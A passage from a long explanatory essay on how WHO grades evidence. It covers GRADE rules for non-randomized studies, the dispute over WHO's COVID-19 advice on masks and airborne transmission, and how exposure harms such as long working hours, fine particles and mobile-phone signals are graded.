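- They can raise the rating if places that carried out a programme more fully had better results, which treats implementation as a dose.
- They can also raise it if a programme worked despite being carried out badly.
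- They can start non-randomized evidence at high if they assess its biases with a rigorous tool such as ROBINS-I.

Under the first rule, the difference between 17% in Scotland and 2.4% in England would not lower the rating if the panel claimed only that bans prevent some heart attacks. This is honest as long as readers notice how modest the claim is. A finance ministry comparing a ban with other uses of its money would still need to know the size of the effect.

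The last rule comes closest to what the critics asked for, but practice varies within WHO. In a methods annex for its tuberculosis guidelines, WHO bases the starting level on study design alone. Reviewers who follow Core GRADE can't use the rule about badly run programmes, because Core GRADE dropped that reason for raising a rating.

### What the changes leave open

WHO's four-page supplement of 2023 addresses an earlier step, when reviewers decide which studies to look at. Its principles govern every decision to include or exclude a study design, an individual study or a source of data. A team that wants to search only for trials, as two teams did for the HIV testing guideline, should therefore have to justify that choice. The supplement does not remove the first of the three disadvantages that Rehfuess and Akl's interviewee described, because it cannot make ministries fund evaluations of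 policies that are hard to study.

Evidence from outside epidemiology also remains hard to use. Engineers know that a clean stove in one house does little about smoke drifting in from the neighbours, so supplying a whole village should work better. Interviewees complained that GRADE could treat this knowledge only as separate, very low-quality evidence. Hilton Boon and colleagues describe a similar case from WHO's malaria guidelines. In some models, protecting only part of a community can harm the rest, and the reviewers struggled to fit this into a summary table alongside the trials.

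The main unsettled question is whether evidence from the best non-randomized designs should start with a GRADE rating above low. In one such design, the interrupted time series, researchers record an outcome many times before and after a policy begins, and look for a sudden change in its level or trend. They compare a population with its own past, so stable differences between populations, such as wealth, cannot confound the result. Atle Fretheim and colleagues (2013) tested the design on data from a randomized trial of a programme to improve doctors' prescribing. They ignored the control group, analysed the intervention group's data as a time series, and got an estimate that agreed with the trial's.

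One trial is limited evidence, and the design has a known weakness. If a government raises tobacco taxes in the same month it bans smoking in bars, a time series cannot separate the two effects. Hilton Boon and colleagues report that the GRADE Working Group has sought a sound way to rate such studies higher since it began, but has not received a clear proposal. They planned to write criteria for when a time series deserves a moderate rating. Core GRADE, published four years later, still gives non-randomized evidence on the effects of interventions a starting rating of low.

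## Did evidence standards delay WHO on masks and airborne spread?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the argument over trials and other kinds of evidence spread from methods journals to newspapers. Critics said WHO recommended masks too late and took far too long to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and some blamed its standards of evidence.

The accusation combines the question of how the virus travels with the question of whether advising people to wear masks reduces infection. Researchers answer the first with physics, outbreak investigations and air samples. The second is about the effect of a policy, which trials can help to answer. Even if a virus spreads through the air, mask advice may achieve little if few people follow it.

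### From "NOT airborne" to "through the air"

Health agencies traditionally distinguished three main ways for a respiratory virus to spread. Droplets from a cough can land in someone's eyes, nose or mouth. People can touch a contaminated surface and then their face. Or they can inhale aerosols, particles small enough to float. Distance and handwashing help against the first two, but protection against aerosols requires ventilation and, for health workers, respirators. These are tight-fitting masks, such as the N95, that filter fine particles.

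WHO initially treated COVID-19 as a disease spread by droplets and contaminated surfaces. Its first infection-control guidance, on 10 January 2020, recommended precautions against aerosols only during certain hospital procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube (WHYY, 2020). *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) recounts that the Director-General called the virus airborne at a press conference on 11 February, then apologized for using "the military word" and said he had meant droplets.

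On 28 March WHO told the public in a graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and that the droplets were "too heavy to hang in the air". WHO was more careful in the scientific brief it updated the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). In the brief, WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne spread, accepted that such spread might occur during some medical procedures, and asked for further studies. That evidence did not justify the flat denial in the graphic.

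WHO changed its advice on masks sooner. On 6 April it said there was no evidence that healthy people could avoid infection by wearing masks in the community, but it left the decision to governments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recommended cloth masks three days earlier. On 5 June, WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) told governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading and people could not keep apart, for example on buses and trains. WHO admitted that the policy was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". Greenhalgh's *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) dates WHO's support for more extensive mask-wearing to December 2020.

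On 6 July 2020, two aerosol researchers, Morawska and Milton, appealed to health agencies to recognize airborne spread in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). The appeal had the support of 239 scientists, including Morawska and Milton. According to CIDRAP, members of the group say they had warned WHO at the start of the pandemic. On 9 July, WHO published a new brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). WHO now accepted that short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out", but maintained that spread by aerosols from ordinary breathing and talking "has not been demonstrated".

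WHO's public information page did not state until 30 April 2021 that people could catch the virus from aerosols that hang in the air or "travel farther than 1 metre". Naked Capitalism's *WHO, CDC Throw in the Towel on Covid Aerosol Transmission* (2021) reproduced the wording. WHO added the word "airborne" in December, almost 21 months after the graphic.

In April 2024 WHO published a report on terms for all pathogens that spread through the air. The report drops the old size boundary between droplets and aerosols and calls them all "infectious respiratory particles". "Through the air" covers inhaling these particles, at any distance, and having them land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over* welcomed the plain language. But the report defines terms and does not set out what hospitals should do. Lisa Brosseau, an aerosol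 expert, told KFF Health News that major barriers to protecting health workers remained, including cost.

### How the virus travels

A small droplet's falling speed is proportional to the square of its diameter, so a droplet half as wide takes four times as long to reach the floor. In still air, and ignoring evaporation, a 100-micrometre droplet takes about six seconds to fall 1.5 metres. A 10-micrometre droplet takes about 8 minutes, and a 5-micrometre droplet about 33 minutes. Morawska and Milton point out that ordinary indoor air currents would carry a 5-micrometre droplet tens of metres before it landed.

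WHO's briefs put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at about 5 micrometres, but nothing changes abruptly at that size. A 10-micrometre particle counted as a "respiratory droplet" in those briefs, yet it would stay in the air for several minutes.

These calculations show that particles from a person's breath can float across a room, but not that the particles carry enough live virus to infect anyone. WHO correctly noted in July 2020 that nobody knew the infectious dose.

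Outbreaks supplied some of the missing evidence. In a restaurant in Guangzhou, China, people at neighbouring tables became infected after eating near an infected diner, and researchers who watched the security video saw no direct or indirect contact between the groups. At a choir rehearsal in Washington state, one singer appears to have infected up to 52 of the 60 others. WHO replied that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain such clusters. That was plausible for the choir, whose members had shared snacks and stacked chairs, but less plausible for the restaurant. Because investigators tend to study striking outbreaks, these cases are better evidence that airborne spread happens than of how often it happens.

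Air samples were inconclusive at first. Some hospital studies had found the virus's genetic material in the air and others had not, and by July 2020 none had found live virus. Live virus had survived for up to 16 hours in laboratory aerosols, but WHO objected that the machines did not produce aerosols the way a human cough does. In August a team in Florida reported live virus in hospital air up to 4.8 metres from patients. *Characterization of hospital airborne SARS-CoV-2* later found viral genetic material on fine particles, particularly where staff gathered. WHO changed its public wording more than eight months after the Florida report.

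WHO demanded less evidence for spread through surfaces. In the July brief, it acknowledged that no report had directly demonstrated infection from a surface, but called this a likely route because the virus contaminated surfaces near patients and related viruses could spread that way. Morawska and Milton had made the same kind of argument for aerosols, citing evidence that the virus survives in fine droplets and that other respiratory viruses travel in them. They conceded that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete, but said it was "similarly incomplete" for large droplets and surfaces.

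Most people caught the virus at close range, which WHO also took as a sign that droplets were responsible. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who exhales them, much as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. Greenhalgh and colleagues are right that infection at close range does not show which route was responsible.

### Does mask advice reduce infection?

WHO commissioned a systematic review of distancing, masks and eye protection from a team led by Derek Chu and Holger Schünemann, one of GRADE's developers. The team published it in *The Lancet* on 1 June 2020. They found no randomized trials of these measures against COVID-19 or the related diseases SARS and MERS, only observational studies. They estimated that about 3 in 100 people with masks became infected, compared with 17 in 100 without.

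Chu and colleagues left the certainty at low rather than raising it for the large effect, because of possible bias and inconsistent results. Most of the studies were of health workers. In the three from other settings, the benefit was considerably smaller (relative risk 0.56), so a low rating was reasonable for a government considering masks for shoppers and commuters.

Two randomized trials followed. In spring 2020, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues enrolled some 6,000 Danish adults, gave about half of them 50 surgical masks each, and advised that half to wear one outside the home. In the mask group, 1.8% were infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, but the confidence interval ran from 46% lower odds of infection to 23% higher. Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn masks exactly as instructed. The trial tested only whether a mask protects its wearer. In June, WHO recommended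 fabric masks mainly to stop infected people from spreading the virus. The trial could not measure that effect because few other Danes wore masks at the time.

Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested that wider effect in 600 villages in Bangladesh from November 2020 to April 2021. In half, staff handed out masks and encouraged people to wear them. Correct mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9% less common. If the benefit rose in proportion to mask-wearing, universal mask-wearing would prevent about a third of these infections, but the trial did not test this.

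The estimate is also fragile. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and found that the two groups had almost the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 in the villages given masks and 1,106 in the others. The percentages differed because staff knew which villages were getting masks and had enrolled more people there. Abaluck and colleagues found a clearer benefit from surgical masks than from cloth ones.

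In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Ten of its trials compared medical masks with no masks in the community, but only the Danish and Bangladeshi ones took place during the pandemic.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, review of observational studies | Wearing a mask or not | Odds ratio 0.15 (0.07 to 0.34) | Low |
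| Danish trial, 4,862 people completed | Masks and advice, or neither | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.54 to 1.23) | No separate rating |
| Bangladesh trial, 342,183 people | Villages with or without mask promotion | Prevalence ratio 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) | No separate rating |
| Cochrane review, flu-like or COVID-like illness | Medical masks or none | Risk ratio 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) | Moderate |
| Cochrane review, laboratory-confirmed infection | Medical masks or none | Risk ratio 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | Moderate |

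Jefferson and colleagues concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". The last row of the table is weak support for that conclusion because its interval includes both 28% fewer infections, which most governments would consider worthwhile, and 42% more. A panel that set a threshold for a worthwhile benefit would have had good reason to lower the rating further for imprecision.

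Many commentators went further and said that masks don't work. Jefferson encouraged this by telling an interviewer that there was no evidence they made any difference. In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The review could not establish whether wearing a mask reduced a person's own risk.

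Her distinction matters to someone deciding whether to wear a mask in a crowded clinic. It is less useful to a health minister, who can usually only promote or require masks, because low uptake is part of the effect of such a policy. Soares-Weiser's word "inconclusive" is also hard to reconcile with two ratings of moderate certainty, so some of the confusion began in the review.

### Why was WHO so cautious?

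Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute WHO's position largely to the experts it relied on. Most members of its expert group on infection control were hospital clinicians trained in infectious diseases. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe them as strong adherents of evidence-based medicine who were reluctant to consider anything but randomized trials. WHO's June mask guidance offers some support for this account, because in it WHO called for "randomized trials in multiple settings" to fill gaps in knowledge about airborne spread. A trial can test whether respirators or air filters prevent infections, but it provides only indirect evidence of whether a virus spreads through the air.

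However, WHO did not consistently require trials before giving advice. In the same guidance, it advised health workers in affected areas to wear masks throughout their shifts, while acknowledging that no study had evaluated the practice. It encouraged public masking five months before the results of the Danish trial came out, then extended that advice in December 2020, two weeks after the trial had failed to show a clear benefit. It also advised people to keep one metre apart, which no trial had tested.

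An older belief about droplets explains the inconsistency better. Early in the 20th century, the American health official Charles Chapin argued that most infections spread by contact and that air posed little danger. His view helped displace the theory that diseases came from foul air, and it became standard teaching. *How did we get here* traces part of the confusion in 2020 to the gap between historical definitions and what researchers now know about how pathogens move through air. If WHO's advisers began by assuming that respiratory viruses travel in droplets, they would have demanded proof of the aerosol route and accepted weaker evidence for surfaces.

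Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist from 2019 to 2022, gave a similar explanation in an interview with *Science* as she left, reproduced in Medical Brief's *WHO's chief scientist regrets delay in declaring SARS-CoV-2 airborne*. She said WHO had started from a model based on flu and should have called the virus airborne "much earlier, based on the available evidence." She did not mention GRADE or a shortage of trials.

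The make-up of the expert group probably helped the doctrine survive. Aerosol physicists would have known that a 10-micrometre droplet does not drop straight to the floor. WHO says outside experts with relevant technical backgrounds reviewed the July brief. But according to Greenhalgh and colleagues, no aerosol scientists co-wrote WHO's later living guideline or the review it commissioned on airborne spread. John Conly, who chaired the expert group, co-wrote both the commissioned review and the 2023 Cochrane review. Swaminathan said that WHO's technical departments wrote the guidelines while her division only set the rules for writing them, and that nobody had asked her to get involved. She advised her successor to step in early when evidence from other disciplines challenges WHO's understanding.

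Greenhalgh and colleagues had already taken a side in the dispute. They chose documents that would help them study a power struggle between two groups of scientists, and they did not interview the members of WHO's group. Their study is useful for learning who advised WHO and what WHO published, but its claims about motives are interpretations.

Shortages affected WHO's advice on equipment. In June 2020 its panel considered the supply, cost and fair distribution of respirators, and said health workers could use them more widely if they were plentiful. WHO also warned that public demand for medical masks could deprive hospitals of them. But shortages were no reason to discourage homemade cloth masks that April, and they were irrelevant to whether the virus was airborne. Quebec's health authorities also relied on the droplet theory, and the province's public health institute was still denying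 airborne spread in a labour tribunal after the health minister had confirmed that there were enough N95s. This suggests that, at least in Quebec, the droplet theory could persist without a shortage.

WHO's defenders argue that it was right to be cautious with so little data. In summer 2020 Conly and other members of the group wrote that clinical and epidemiological reports favoured droplets and contact and did "not support significant airborne transmission". Greenhalgh and colleagues found few sources cited for this: a family outbreak, a hospital case with negative air samples, and a flight on which nobody became infected. According to the review that WHO commissioned in 2021, firm conclusions about airborne spread were still impossible. Swaminathan also said critics could be called unfair, since WHO had recommended ventilation and masks. The July brief does include advice to ventilate closed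 spaces and avoid indoor crowds.

On 28 March WHO told the public that the virus was not airborne, when the thin data justified saying only "we don't know yet". The uncertainty was also no reason to choose the less protective option. WHO's brief of 29 March acknowledges that the CDC and its European counterpart were recommending airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, with medical masks as a fallback if respirators ran short. Both agencies had access to much the same evidence as WHO but made the opposite assumption while they waited for more.

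### How much of the delay was due to grading?

Formal grading had little to do with the delay in recognizing airborne spread, because WHO did not grade that evidence. WHO described its July brief as "not a systematic review" but a compilation of rapid reviews, informed by discussions with experts, and gave no certainty rating for any route of transmission. Grading might even have helped the aerosol scientists, since reviewers would have had to apply the same criteria to air, droplets and surfaces and explain any difference in the ratings.

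Grading did not stop WHO from acting on public masking. Chu and colleagues published their low-certainty rating on 1 June, and WHO issued new advice four days later. The earlier claim that there was "no evidence" may reflect a habit of discounting everything except direct trials. If so, that habit delayed the advice by about two months, measured against the CDC's advice of 3 April. But WHO called its 19 March guidance, *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020), "rapid advice", and it was also worried about supplies, so the delay cannot be blamed entirely on evidence standards.

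The advice on respirators gives the critics their strongest case. In June the panel had reviews of trials, mostly about flu and similar illnesses, which found no statistically significant advantage for N95s over medical masks. It also had low-certainty observational evidence, from studies of coronaviruses, that N95s might protect better. The great majority of the panel continued to support medical masks for routine care, and WHO described some of the studies as a "demonstration of equivalence", although a trial can fail to detect a difference that exists. Under GRADE, reviewers should have considered lowering the trials' rating for indirectness, because most of the trials studied other viruses, and for imprecision if the confidence intervals included a worthwhile benefit. The panel seems to have trusted the trials more than GRADE's rules allow.

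WHO gave much of its early advice without the full guideline process, as it had in earlier emergencies. The panel on infection control met at least weekly and relied on expedited reviews and expert consensus, and the June recommendations carry no grades for strength or certainty. WHO's handbook allows one to three months for a rapid guideline, so a team that started in March 2020 could have finished by the time Morawska and Milton published their appeal. The GRC could then have questioned the panel's lack of aerosol scientists. But the handbook exempts documents that only report facts, so WHO could announce that a virus was not airborne without asking the GRC, even though its advice on distance, ventilation and respirators depended on that claim.

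## How is evidence graded when the question is whether an exposure is harmful?

WHO assesses many exposures as well as treatments, to determine whether things like traffic noise, polluted air and 60-hour working weeks make people ill. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to breathe diesel fumes for 20 years, because it would be unethical and few would stay in the study. Instead they study people who were exposed anyway, give the substance to animals, and test its effects on cells in a laboratory.

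Studies of people, animals and cells all have gaps. Workers who handle a solvent may also smoke more than office staff. Researchers can randomize rats, but usually give them far higher doses than people encounter, and rats may process the substance differently. An experiment on cells can show that a chemical damages DNA but not whether a living body would repair the damage. Reviewers therefore have to rate each kind of evidence and then decide what they show together, a step that reviewers of drug trials can mostly skip.

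### Choosing what to compare

To ask whether an exposure is harmful, reviewers replace the "intervention" in PICO with an "exposure", which makes a PECO question. *A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* gives the example of whether swallowing chemical X over a long period causes effect Y in adult rats, compared with unexposed rats. Reviewers have to specify the route, duration and range of doses, since a substance that is harmless on the skin may be poisonous to drink.

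The comparator is often harder to choose than in a drug trial, because nobody breathes perfectly clean air or lives in silence. Rebecca Morgan and colleagues (2018), who worked on GRADE's guidance for environmental health, describe several options. Reviewers can estimate how much risk rises with each additional 10 decibels of noise, compare the most exposed people with the least exposed, or compare people above and below a limit that a regulator could realistically enforce.

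A poorly chosen comparison group can hide a real harm. When WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) studied long working hours, their reviewers compared people who worked at least 55 hours a week with people who worked 35 to 40. They left out anyone who worked fewer than 35 hours, because some people work short hours due to illness. Including them would have made long hours look safer than they are.

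### Four ways to combine the evidence

In 2009, a group of scientists and clinicians began developing the Navigation Guide, a method for reviewing environmental hazards. *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology* (Woodruff and Sutton, 2014) describes how the group combined GRADE's method for rating studies with the method that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, uses to combine human and animal evidence. The Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT), part of the US National Toxicology Program, developed a similar method. GRADE's developers have also written guidance on exposures, and IARC follows a rulebook called the Preamble.

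| Scheme | Starting level for human studies | Starting level for animal experiments | How reviewers combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation Guide | Moderate for all observational studies | High | One of five verdicts, from "known to be toxic" to "probably not toxic" |
| OHAT | Depends on design; usually moderate for cohort studies | High | A grid of human and animal ratings gives "known", "presumed" or "suspected" hazard, or a weaker verdict; evidence on mechanisms can move it |
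| GRADE | Low, or high with a detailed bias tool such as ROBINS-I | High, but usually lowered for indirectness | No fixed grid; reviewers rate certainty about the effect in people |
| IARC Preamble | None | None | Experts judge each stream, then apply rules that lead to Group 1, 2A, 2B or 3 |

OHAT's reviewers set the starting level by counting how many of four design features a study has: the researchers controlled the exposure, the exposure came before the outcome, the outcome data are on individuals, and there was a comparison group. A study with all four starts at high. A cohort study, which follows exposed and unexposed people over time, normally has all but the first, so it starts at moderate.

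IARC's experts classify the evidence from people and the evidence from animals separately, each as sufficient, limited or inadequate, or as suggesting that the agent does not cause cancer. They classify the evidence on mechanisms as strong, limited or inadequate. Sufficient evidence in people puts an agent in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". Limited evidence in people plus sufficient evidence in animals normally puts it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", and either one alone normally puts it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic".

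The Navigation Guide was first tested on PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. The reviewers concluded that PFOA reduces fetal growth, and rated the evidence sufficient in both people and other mammals. Woodruff and Sutton compared this review with 14 earlier expert reviews, none of which had systematically assessed risk of bias or combined the human and animal evidence into an overall rating. The reviewers also found that no animal study had reported concealing which animals would get the chemical, a basic safeguard in human trials. Animal experiments may in principle deserve a high starting rating, but these had lost part of the advantage randomization is supposed to provide.

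Woodruff and Sutton defend the moderate starting level partly by arguing that, since ethics rules out nearly all experiments on people, observational studies are the "gold standard" among the evidence available. This is a poor reason to rate such studies higher, though a good one to use them, because confounding biases them just as much when no trial is possible. The results of trials and observational studies mostly differ little on average, which is a somewhat better argument for the moderate starting level. Woodruff and Sutton left open whether the choice of starting level changes the final rating, but it probably changed the rating for long working hours.

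### Does a 55-hour week cause heart disease?

In *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease*, Li, Pega and colleagues (2020) asked whether long hours raise the risk of this disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. They compared working 41–48, 49–54, and 55 or more hours a week with working 35–40 hours. They screened 4,631 records and found 37 studies with 768,751 participants in 13 countries. Of the studies, 26 were cohort studies and 11 were case-control studies, which compare the past working hours of people who already have the disease with those of healthy people.

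At least two reviewers rated each study for nine kinds of bias. Every study relied on people's own reports of their hours. The team accepted this because earlier research had checked such reports against objective measurements. Most of the cohort studies adjusted for age, sex and socioeconomic position. The team treated the case-control studies as supporting evidence only, since most had unrepresentative participants and adjusted poorly for confounding.

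The case-control results were inconsistent. Two studies found that people working 41–48 hours had about a quarter of the odds of heart disease of those working standard hours, while two older ones found that any overtime roughly doubled the odds. The cohort results were much more consistent.

A separate team reviewed stroke. The main results for both diseases appear below. The stroke figures are those reported by Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*.

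| Outcome | Hours a week | Studies | Relative risk (95% interval) | Certainty | Verdict on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from heart disease | 41–48 | 13 | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.12) | Low | Inadequate evidence |
| Death from heart disease | 49–54 | 11 | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) | Low | Inadequate evidence |
| Death from heart disease | 55 or more | 16 | 1.17 (1.05 to 1.31) | Moderate | Sufficient evidence |
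| Having a stroke | 41–48 | 12 | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.14) | Low | Inadequate evidence |
| Having a stroke | 49–54 | 17 | 1.13 (1.00 to 1.28) | Moderate | Limited evidence |
| Having a stroke | 55 or more | 7 | 1.35 (1.13 to 1.61) | Moderate | Sufficient evidence |

The label "death from heart disease" is slightly inaccurate. Only two of the 16 studies in the third row counted deaths alone, although one of those two supplied more than half the participants. The other 14 counted fatal and non-fatal cases together.

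The team used the Navigation Guide, so the evidence started at moderate, and the rating for 55 hours or more stayed there. Under GRADE's usual rules, it would have started at low. It would probably have stayed low, because a relative risk of 1.17 is far too small to raise the rating and the risk does not rise steadily with hours. A moderate rating is easier to justify for the stroke evidence under either method, because the risk rises with each successive category of hours.

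The step from "moderate certainty" to "sufficient evidence of harmfulness" is also a judgement. The Navigation Guide defines evidence as sufficient when reviewers can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". A table in Li and colleagues' heart disease review matches "sufficient" with high certainty and "limited" with moderate. They could still choose "sufficient" because the method also lets reviewers consider the direction of the effect and other features of the data. But Pega and colleagues later acknowledged that confounding might remain and that nobody could be certain long hours were the cause, which sounds closer to "limited".

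Mika Kivimäki and three colleagues made a similar objection in 2020, stating in their title that the evidence did not support the conclusions. They knew the data well, since 24 of the 26 cohort studies had come from an analysis Kivimäki led in 2015. Rugulies, who had taken the other side as a member of the WHO/ILO working group, summarizes the dispute in *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (2024). Part of the dispute is about how to treat smoking, diet and exercise. Smoking, for example, could easily be both a confounder and part of how long hours cause harm. It is a confounder, and researchers should adjust for it, if people who work long hours already tended to smoke. But if long hours lead people to smoke, adjusting for smoking would hide some of the harm.

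Kivimäki's group also argued that the harm might be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position. In the review, the relative risk was 1.43 for these workers and 0.94 for those of high position. The working group replied that its conclusions stood. It considered the evidence on social position inconclusive because the data came from only a few rich European countries. A large Danish study found a similar pattern, but the review already included it, so it is not independent confirmation.

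If Kivimäki's group is right about social position, long working hours are still a hazard because they harm some people. But the estimated number of deaths could be wrong, since WHO and the ILO applied a single relative risk to everyone.

### From the verdict to 745,194 deaths

To estimate deaths, Pega and colleagues calculated what share of all deaths from each disease would not have happened if everyone had worked standard hours. With only one harmful category, the formula is:

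share = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. If 20% of people had worked long hours and the relative risk were 1.17, the share would be 0.034 ÷ 1.034, or about 3.3%. Pega and colleagues did this calculation by country, sex and age group. Worldwide, they attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to long working hours: 346,753 from heart disease (3.7% of 9.4 million) and 398,441 from stroke (6.9% of 5.7 million).

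The result depends heavily on who counts as exposed. In 2016, 8.9% of people worked at least 55 hours a week, but a 3.7% share of heart deaths implies that closer to 23% were exposed. Much of the gap probably arises because the team classified people by their longest hours in any year from 2001 to 2010, on the theory that damage to the heart persists. Somebody who worked 55 hours a week for one year and 40 for the other nine would count as exposed. When the team used each person's most common category instead, its estimate of deaths fell substantially.

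The stroke figure has another weakness. The reviewers had judged the evidence sufficient for non-fatal strokes but inadequate for deaths from stroke, so the team applied the relative risk for non-fatal strokes to deaths. This is reasonable if, as the team assumed, long hours affect both risks equally.

The published uncertainty range for heart deaths, 319,658 to 373,848, looks much too narrow. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 1.05 to 1.31, and with exposure held at 23%, those two values would give roughly 105,000 and 616,000 deaths. A calculation that let errors cancel out between countries could produce a range this narrow, but every country used the same relative risk, so an error in it would shift all their estimates in the same direction.

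The verdict also affected the death toll, because WHO and the ILO estimated deaths only where the evidence was "sufficient" and the result was statistically significant. If the reviewers had chosen "limited" for heart disease, the estimate would have dropped by almost half, even with the same data. The same rule excluded strokes among people working 49–54 hours a week, so the total could be too low as well as too high.

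### WHO's air quality guidelines

WHO has changed GRADE's starting level in its own guidelines too. According to *Development of the WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, WHO adapted the method for noise because observational studies are usually the only evidence available. For the 2021 air quality guidelines, the reviewers framed what *Update of the WHO global air quality guidelines* (Pérez Velasco and Jarosińska, 2022) calls PECOS questions, in which the S stands for study design. They started observational evidence at moderate, then lowered or raised the rating for GRADE's usual reasons.

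Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek (2020) pooled 25 studies of fine particles and found that the death rate from natural causes was 8% higher for every extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air (95% interval 6% to 9%). They started the certainty rating at moderate and raised it to high because risk rose with concentration. If they had started at low, the same reasoning would have produced a moderate rating.

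A rating of high seems defensible here. The effect is small, but many studies in different countries found it, and the results were precise. The relationship between long working hours and heart disease was much less consistent. Both bodies of evidence started at the same level, so the difference in the final ratings came from the data.

WHO then used the results to halve its recommended limit on the annual average concentration of fine particles, from 10 micrograms per cubic metre to 5. The new limit is close to the lowest concentrations at which the studies detected a higher death rate.

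### Do checklists throw away good studies?

Kyle Steenland and colleagues (2020) argue that risk-of-bias checklists work badly for studies of exposures. In many checklists, one poor score can decide the rating of a whole study, and reviewers may then exclude the study or give it little weight. Steenland's team wants reviewers to assess instead which way each bias would push the result and by how much.

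Errors in measuring exposure can make a harmful chemical look safer than it is. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers from 10 to 15 per 1,000 workers, a relative risk of 1.5. Poor records put 20% of the exposed workers in the unexposed group and the same number of unexposed workers in the exposed group. The "exposed" group would then have 14 cases per 1,000 and the "unexposed" group 11, so the study would report a relative risk of about 1.27. A reviewer could fairly mark the study as high risk for measurement error, but discarding it would remove evidence of harm.

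Steenland's team also points out that studies with different weaknesses can support each other. If one study could not adjust for smoking and another covered workers who hardly smoked, and both found the same effect, smoking is an unlikely explanation. A checklist that scores studies one at a time misses this. Several of the team had worked for IARC's programme, which relies on expert judgement of this kind, so they were defending a method they had used.

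Experience with one checklist supports part of the complaint. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* reports that a team applying an early version of ROBINS-E, a relative of ROBINS-I, to 74 studies had practical difficulties because reviewers had to compare each study with an ideal randomized trial. The tool also lacked relevant questions on some important sources of bias, including who had funded the research. In the revised version, published in 2024, reviewers also judge the likely direction of bias and whether it is serious enough to threaten the conclusion.

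Woodruff and Sutton had already answered critics of formal methods by arguing that even when a systematic review is done badly, readers can see where it went wrong. An expert who decides privately that a bias is unimportant gives readers nothing to check. There is no single agreed tool for assessing bias, but *The effect of occupational exposure to noise on ischaemic heart disease* notes that the five methods designed for this field assess bias in human studies in similar ways.

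Reviewers can also include studies that score poorly. Li and colleagues kept the cohort studies with a high or probably high risk of bias and compared their results with those of the other cohorts. The relative risks were slightly higher in the weaker studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This approach answers most of Steenland's objection, but it requires enough studies to compare, and many chemicals have only a handful.

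### Mobile phones, people and rats

In 2011 IARC put radiofrequency fields, which include mobile phone signals, in Group 2B, based on limited evidence in both people and animals. WHO later surveyed experts on which possible effects to examine, chose six topics, and commissioned ten systematic reviews, according to *The effects of radiofrequency exposure on male fertility and adverse reproductive outcomes*. The cancer reviews reached very different ratings.

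Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers on people. They found moderate-certainty evidence that using a mobile phone probably does not increase the risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, or of several other tumours of the head. The risk did not rise with years of use or total time spent on calls. Under the plan for the review, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, reviewers were to use an adapted version of OHAT's bias tool and consider whether the results fit outside evidence, such as trends in brain tumour rates.

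Meike Mevissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies and concluded with high certainty that exposure increased gliomas and malignant heart schwannomas in male rats. Schwannomas are tumours of the tissue around nerves. The conclusion relied heavily on two large experiments. In one, by the US National Toxicology Program, 6 of 90 male rats developed heart schwannomas at the highest dose of one type of signal, compared with none of 90 unexposed rats. That dose, averaged over the whole body, was 75 times the usual limit for the public.

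Both ratings can be right. A high rating for rats means the fields probably caused tumours in those rats, under those conditions. Reviewers applying this finding to people have to consider the rats' higher dose and whole-body exposure, as well as the differences between species, and under GRADE they would lower the rating for indirectness.

Critics argued that the human review had missed a real effect. John Frank and colleagues said that many of the studies measured phone use crudely, an error that makes an exposure look safer than it is. In Interphone, a large international case-control study, the heaviest tenth of users had 40% higher odds of glioma, but the researchers could not rule out that patients had overestimated their phone use. Stable brain tumour rates are hard to reconcile with a large effect from ordinary phone use, though a small effect, or one limited to very heavy users,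 might not show up in those rates.

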